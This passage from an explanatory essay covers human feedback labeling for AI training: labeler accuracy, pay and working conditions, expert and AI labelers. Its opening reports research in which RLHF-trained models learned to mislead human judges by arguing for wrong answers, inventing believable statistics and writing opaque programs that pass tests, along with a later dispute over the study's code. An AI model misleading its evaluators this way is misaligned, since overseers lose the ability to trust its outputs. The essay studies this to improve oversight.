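| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so judges relied on tests, and incorrect programs could pass every test the judges wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so low effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

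In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reported that Wen had defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

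The reported bugs affect how the models came to write misleading answers, so the experiment is no longer good evidence that properly run training would produce them. It still shows that such answers can get past paid and motivated judges, because real people approved more of them. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems. The dispute is about how strong the effect is under ordinary conditions, which these experiments can't settle.

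The judges also had only three minutes per passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes an ordinary reader around 15 minutes, so the judges could search for a quotation but could not read the whole passage. The study therefore tested their lack of time more than their lack of knowledge, and a team that pays for longer sessions might see a much smaller effect.

### What time, pay, instructions and tools can fix

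Extra time helps labelers much more when the evidence is in front of them, as it was for Wen and colleagues' hurried judges, than when they have to know where to look, as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did. In the later part of that experiment, the freelancers could take more than 20 minutes, but few did.

Bonuses had little visible effect on accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI model improved by imitating their questioning. This made no measurable difference, and nobody earned the bonus. In the second, the later participants got an extra $15 for every correct answer. Those who saw only the model's answer scored 74% with or without the bonus. These people had passed a trial task and seemed willing to work, so bonuses may have had little room to increase their effort. Bonuses could still matter for crowdworkers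 who skip checks they know how to make.

Among the earlier freelancers, those who received GPT-4's list of suggested research questions did slightly worse than those who did not, 72% against 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so people who followed the list closely wasted much of their twenty minutes. The disadvantage disappeared among the later group, who had different instructions as well as the bonus. A cheaper change might be to show the model's answer only after the labeler has looked into the question, which researchers have proposed as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

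Choosing labelers looks more promising. Unassisted scores in the second experiment ranged from 50% to 90%, too wide a spread to be luck alone over 48 questions. A project could find its best labelers by testing them on questions whose answers it already knows. Their skill may be hard to pass on, though. When Recchia and colleagues trained a model on 72 recorded searches by the two best performers, its answers did not improve.

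Teams can also keep only the judgments people are sure of. In the debate experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy across two groups of judges was 61% overall and 75% among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence. Keeping only those confident verdicts would have meant discarding almost three quarters of the total, which is still reasonable when a few reliable labels are more useful than many doubtful ones.

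Hiring experts fills a gap in knowledge directly, but only up to the edge of what the experts know. A hard case may cross several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to use people who can't give the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist may not know what a patient has but be sure that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each question has *K* options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, with each equally likely to be chosen. A model that is right with probability *A* will pick the ruled-out option with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1), so:

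A = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option)

If a model picks the option that experts ruled out on 10% of four-option questions, its accuracy is about 70%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to identify the correct answers, but it needs more questions than an ordinary answer key would. It also overstates the model's accuracy if experts mostly rule out options that no competent model would choose.

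These measures don't help when nobody available can recognize the error and no source exposes it. Experts often disagree on hard judgments, as the graders for *GDPval* did. A manager can then record the disagreement or drop the question, which Irving and Askell regarded as a powerful option. An AI system that answers "I don't know" may be safer than one trained on its supervisors' guesses.

### Whether the lessons carry over to more capable AI

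Irving and Askell expected findings about human judges to outlast any particular training method. "The algorithms may change; humans will not," they wrote. People trusted confident prose and skipped tedious checks when they read a weak model's text in 2019, and they do the same with a strong model's. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, extend the argument to current systems in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They point out that human judgments enter at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing AI agents as they work.

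They list five bottlenecks: biased and context-dependent judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about counterfactuals, and too little expertise to check some answers. The labeling projects of 2019 to 2022 ran into most of these on a small scale. On this view, those projects' experience with screening, feedback and disagreement is early practice for the harder job of supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

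The opposing argument is that most of those methods relied on somebody who knew better than the labeler. Gold items need a trusted answer, and labeler calibration needs a researcher who can explain why a choice was wrong. When the researchers can't see the error either, a labeler who agrees with them 90% of the time may only share their blind spots. The usual quality metrics would then look good while the model learned from the labels to say false things that educated people believe.

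Reinforcement learning can also find weaknesses that neither the labelers nor the researchers knew they had, because it tries many thousands of answers and strengthens whatever scores well. A contractor who finds a shortcut, by contrast, wants to finish early and usually repeats the same trick until someone notices.

A looser version of the comparison treats the AI as the contractor. Research teams learned to give labelers work they couldn't fully check, as people also do with AI agents. But a labeler can lose a job or a good reference, and works under laws and ordinary social expectations. Voudouris and colleagues note that AI systems remain outside the norms and institutions that make delegating to people "tolerably safe". Replacing a model with another copy of itself also keeps the same faults, whereas a new contractor would have different ones.

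Regularly testing the labelers is the lesson with the strongest case for carrying over. A team can plant errors that outside experts have verified, keep the answers from the labelers and the researchers who supervise them, and compare the labelers' accuracy with the accuracy they would get by accepting everything the model wrote. Recchia and colleagues recommend repeating such tests as problems get harder and models improve. If labelers stop doing better on some subject than they would by accepting everything, more of their labels on that subject will mostly teach the model what they find convincing.

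## Pay, working conditions, and the turn to experts and AI labelers

A labeler who could catch an error will look for it only if it's worth the time, which depends partly on how the project pays. Suppose a comparison takes five minutes to do carefully and one minute to do badly. At 25 cents per comparison, a careful labeler earns $3 an hour and a hurried one earns $15. If the project pays $15 an hour instead, both earn the same, but each careful label costs the researchers $1.25.

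A hurried label may be worse value than a careful one, even at a fifth of the price. If careful labelers are wrong 15% of the time and hurried ones 35%, and their mistakes are random, a careful label is worth 0.49 of a perfect one and a hurried label 0.09. The information in one perfect label would then cost $2.55 from careful labelers and $2.78 from hurried ones. This comparison is sensitive to the error rates, since hurried labelers would be cheaper, at $1.56, if they were wrong only 30% of the time. But people in a hurry are also more likely to take the same shortcuts, and buying more labels doesn't correct the errors they share.

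Labelers paid by the hour earn just as much if they work slowly. OpenAI's 2020 summarization team paid by the hour and kept only labelers who met a minimum speed.

Anthropic used both schemes in 2022. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of its datasets. The researchers found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could easily pay by the hour. They gave no figures for the difference, and pay may not be the cause, because the two sites attract different people. Neither company published a test in which similar people did the same task under both schemes.

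### Who the labelers were

OpenAI sent voluntary, anonymous surveys to its labelers in both 2020 and 2022.

| | Reddit summaries, 2020 (21 replies) | InstructGPT, 2022 (19 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Age | 43% in their twenties, nobody 60 or over | 74% under 35, nobody 65 or over |
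| University degree | 85% | 89% |

Each reply counts for about five percentage points, and roughly half of the InstructGPT labelers didn't reply, so small differences between the columns mean little. The InstructGPT paper describes its labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which is true of their nationalities only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia.

Both groups were much better educated than the general population, and neither survey included anyone of retirement age. A labeler in their twenties can judge whether an answer about pensions is clear, but may not notice that it leaves out what a retired person most needs to know.

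### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labelers were only one of several groups whose preferences shaped the model. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled borderline cases in the chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts used to train the reward model, so they decided which tasks it learned to judge. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward the employees' contacts.

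These groups can want different things. A customer might want a chatbot that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, while the people using it would rather get an answer and leave. The labelers couldn't see where a prompt came from or how the customer would use the response, so they had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. About 96% of the data was in English.

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons, which hid many of the cases where labelers would have disagreed. They also doubted that the average preference was always the right target. For text that mostly affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to labelers from that group. They also suggested training models that could follow the preferences of different groups, though such models would still affect people outside the group that chose them.

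A more varied team of labelers would have widened the range of preferences the model learned, but perhaps by less than expected. OpenAI selected its labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, then gave them the researchers' instructions. Someone with different values would have been less likely to pass the screening test and, if hired, would still have had to follow the instructions.

### Satisfied contractors and the Kenyan workers

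Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered the survey, 17 said the pay was fair and two were neutral. Eighteen enjoyed the task, and all 19 were glad they had done it, although six found it repetitive. People who had quit or lost the job were probably less likely to answer. But even if everyone who didn't reply was unhappy with the pay, about 40% of the team considered it fair.

In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. The labels were for training a detector to keep such text out of ChatGPT's output and training data. The workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Four workers told Time that the material had left them mentally scarred, and that counseling was rare and unhelpful.

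The companies disputed parts of this account. Sama said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered its other costs, and that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets.

Time and Sama also disagreed about the workload. Time reported that workers had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or two to four minutes each. Sama put the number at 70, or almost eight minutes each. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long and would take around four minutes just to read. If Time's figures are right, workers often had no time to think about a long passage, so the quota would have made the labels worse as well as making the job harder.

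These reports are consistent with the survey. Only about 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model contained sensitive content, while the Kenyan workers read disturbing text all day. InstructGPT's labelers also had regular contact with the researchers, while the Kenyan workers were employed by an intermediary. OpenAI bought both kinds of label within about two years, so its good relations with one team are weak evidence of how it treated labelers in general.

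### Lawsuits and organizing in 2026

The largest Kenyan lawsuits come from people who moderated Facebook posts through Sama, not from those who labeled text for OpenAI. Former moderators allege human trafficking and unfair dismissal and seek more than $1.6 billion from Meta and Sama, according to HapaKenya (2026). In one claim, 30 former moderators seek 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not comply, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

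These cases matter to AI labelers because they raise the question of whether a company is responsible for workers hired through a contractor. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them. OpenAI likewise said in 2023 that pay and counseling were Sama's responsibility. If the courts hold Meta liable, AI companies that label data through Kenyan contractors would have to take more interest in how those contractors treat workers. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

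In April, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama promised them counseling and help finding other work, and said it would keep labeling data and evaluating models. By November, it was winding down and selling its assets, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). In a letter to creditors that Perrigo saw, Sama blamed lawsuits. Workers who win in court may then find little left to collect from Sama, which makes Meta's liability more important to them.

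Sama's collapse is also a setback for the idea that labeling lifts people out of poverty. The company had said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Vota (2026) questioned that claim in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, shortly before the liquidation.

Labelers in Kenya have begun to organize. The Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh nondisclosure agreements (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a labeling company, then worked a second job as the human behind AI "sex bots". He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. Koebler reports that people in this workforce often earn just a few dollars a day. Nondisclosure agreements make it hard for outsiders to learn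 what labelers do and earn, so the public evidence depends heavily on the few who speak to reporters.

### The market for expert labelers

At the other end of the market, AI companies now pay professionals more for an hour than many Kenyan labelers earn in a week. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training, was paying more than $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average. That works out to about 17,600 hours of work a day, or a little over half an hour per contractor, so most of them must have worked occasionally rather than full-time.

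Surge AI, which had supplied labelers to Redwood and for WebGPT, took in over $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters, while Scale AI took in $870 million. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its founder. Days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, although OpenAI said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data and that the phase-out had already begun before the deal. Customers have reason to worry when a competitor owns nearly half of their vendor, because a vendor can learn a lot about what its customers are trying to improve.

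The clearest example of the move toward specialists is xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, which employed many of its labelers directly. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had laid off about 500 generalists, around a third of its labeling team, and planned to expand its specialist group tenfold.

This change happened largely because models improved. A label teaches a model something only if the labeler sees a difference that the model would miss. In 2020, models made mistakes that any careful reader could catch, such as swapping two names in a summary. Once a model seldom makes such mistakes, the useful labels come from experts, such as a tax lawyer who knows that a clause is unenforceable or a physician who notices a missing warning.

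Experts also do a different kind of work. A ten-minute comparison by a physician paid $85 an hour costs about $14, roughly 2,000 times as much as each label in the 2017 robotics and Atari experiments. Few projects could afford 60,000 comparisons at that price. Experts can instead write a task and a rubric that a model then uses to grade many attempts. If this takes two hours and costs $170, and the policy makes 10,000 attempts at the task during training, the expert's time costs less than two cents per attempt.

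Each mistake does more damage under this arrangement, though. A physician who chooses the wrong answer in one comparison produces one bad label among thousands, but if the same physician leaves a dangerous drug interaction out of a rubric, the model isn't penalized for ignoring it in any of the 10,000 attempts. OpenAI's earlier checks on labelers' choices therefore have to be applied to the rubrics instead. There are fewer items to check, but each needs another expert to check it.

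### How a model labels comparisons

An AI labeler is a model that gives the comparison or rating a person would otherwise give. Anthropic popularized the approach in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), which replaced crowdworkers' judgments of harmlessness with a model's but kept human labels for helpfulness. The researchers showed a model a conversation, two replies and a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful reply". They drew the principle at random from a list of 16 so that no single wording would dominate.

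The model's answer provides more than a vote. Before it writes "A" or "B", it assigns each a probability, and the researchers used these as the label:

q = P(A) / [ P(A) + P(B) ]

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest going to other words, then q is 0.75. The preference model learns from this fraction in place of a yes or no:

loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

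Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. The loss is smallest when A scores log(q / (1 − q)) points higher than B, or 1.1 points in this example. A near-even preference therefore produces a small gap in scores, while a single human vote would push the scores as far apart as training allows.

Letting the model reason in writing before choosing improved its judgments but made its probabilities too extreme, usually close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited q to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.4 points.

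People still wrote the principles and many of the prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. But nobody had to compare thousands of pairs of those replies, so the method spares workers some of the exposure that the Kenyan labelers described.

AI labels are also cheaper than human ones. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested them on the Reddit summarization task and estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much. Their best AI labeler agreed with the human choices in OpenAI's 2020 data 78% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's human labelers had agreed with its researchers. People then compared summaries from a policy trained on AI labels with summaries from one trained on human labels, and liked them about equally.

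Some AI labelers favor whichever answer comes first, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A gold-item check would need only a few questions to catch a person who always picked the first answer, but it could miss a model's slight bias toward that answer, which would affect every label the model produced.

### Checking AI labelers against people

Researchers can check whether an AI labeler is good enough by having people judge a sample of the same items. *HumanAgencyBench*, a 2025 test of whether chatbots support their users' ability to make their own choices, did this and also measured how well the people judged.

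Its AI labeler, OpenAI's o3, started each response at ten points and subtracted points for listed faults. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistics problem but doesn't want to be told the answer. The labeler subtracted seven points for giving the full solution and four for failing to ask guiding questions. One model's response explained everything directly and lost all ten points, while another's suggested a small experiment, included questions and lost none.

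The study's Prolific crowdworkers also rated a sample of the responses, about five people per response. Chance-corrected agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.583, compared with 0.320 between an individual crowdworker and the average of the others.

This is good evidence that o3 was a better substitute for the crowd's average than one crowdworker would have been, but not that it was a better judge than the crowd. Averaging removes individual slips and quirks, so a consistent rater has an advantage over any single person, and o3 was also compared with an average that included one more person. The researchers warned against treating crowdworkers as the source of truth and recommended asking professional educators about questions such as whether a response encourages learning.

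AI labelers also agreed more with one another than o3 did with people. On a larger set of responses, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.718 to 0.797. The models may all have applied the rubric more faithfully than the crowdworkers, or they may have shared tendencies that people lack. Rewording the opening of the rubric hardly changed o3's scores, which had an agreement of 0.911 across three versions, but consistent scores can still be wrong. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need experts who had not written the rubric to judge the cases where models and people differed.

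### Judgments of research quality

Models do much worse when they must judge which idea is better without a rubric. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team kept only judgments that researchers had marked as strongly confident, which left 92 pairs. An experienced researcher would match these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60%.

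With 92 pairs, someone who guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model did barely better than guessing. Each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank models whose scores are close.

The gap between models and people is still large, and it appeared on pairs that the researchers found relatively clear. Baig and colleagues explain that this matters for safety because automating safety research would require models to do well at tasks whose results are hard to verify. A developer that used such a model to choose among thousands of safety proposals would be choosing almost at random by experienced researchers' standards.

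Those standards could be wrong. *TASTE* measures which proposals researchers prefer, and nobody has yet carried out all the projects to see which ones succeed. The discussions may also have made the researchers' judgments more alike without making them more accurate, as in OpenAI's 2020 project.

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) makes it less likely that models detect merit that people miss. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers later published in 2026. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI judged the agents' proposals worse than the human papers. The gap was smallest in presentation and largest in the expected chance of success. Proposals unlike anything in the human papers did worst, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The agents often found the directions researchers were working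 on but had trouble turning them into concrete plans.

A weak proposal can read almost as well as a good one, so labelers who can't evaluate the plan may not be able to tell them apart. Crowdworkers would probably be poor judges of this kind of work, and current AI labelers are poor judges of it too.

### What companies still buy human labels for

Human labels remain most valuable where researchers have no other way to check the answer. *TASTE* could not exist without its researchers' judgments, and an AI labeler for medical advice needs physicians to write its rubric and verify a sample of its grades. This takes much less human work than the old sets of 60,000 comparisons, but a mistake in it affects everything the AI labeler later grades.

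Companies also need people to report their own preferences. A model can predict whether a wheelchair user would find a compliment patronizing, but only wheelchair users can show that the prediction is wrong. For such labels, belonging to the relevant group matters more than skill, and neither a credential nor a high score on gold items shows that a labeler belongs to it.

Ordinary review of chatbot conversations also continues, and OpenAI still had thousands of contractors assessing prompts and responses in September 2026. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Real conversations show what users ask for, which invented prompts can miss, but users may not expect a stranger to read them.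 If companies respond by sending fewer real chats to labelers, they will have fewer human judgments for checking how well their AI labelers handle real requests.
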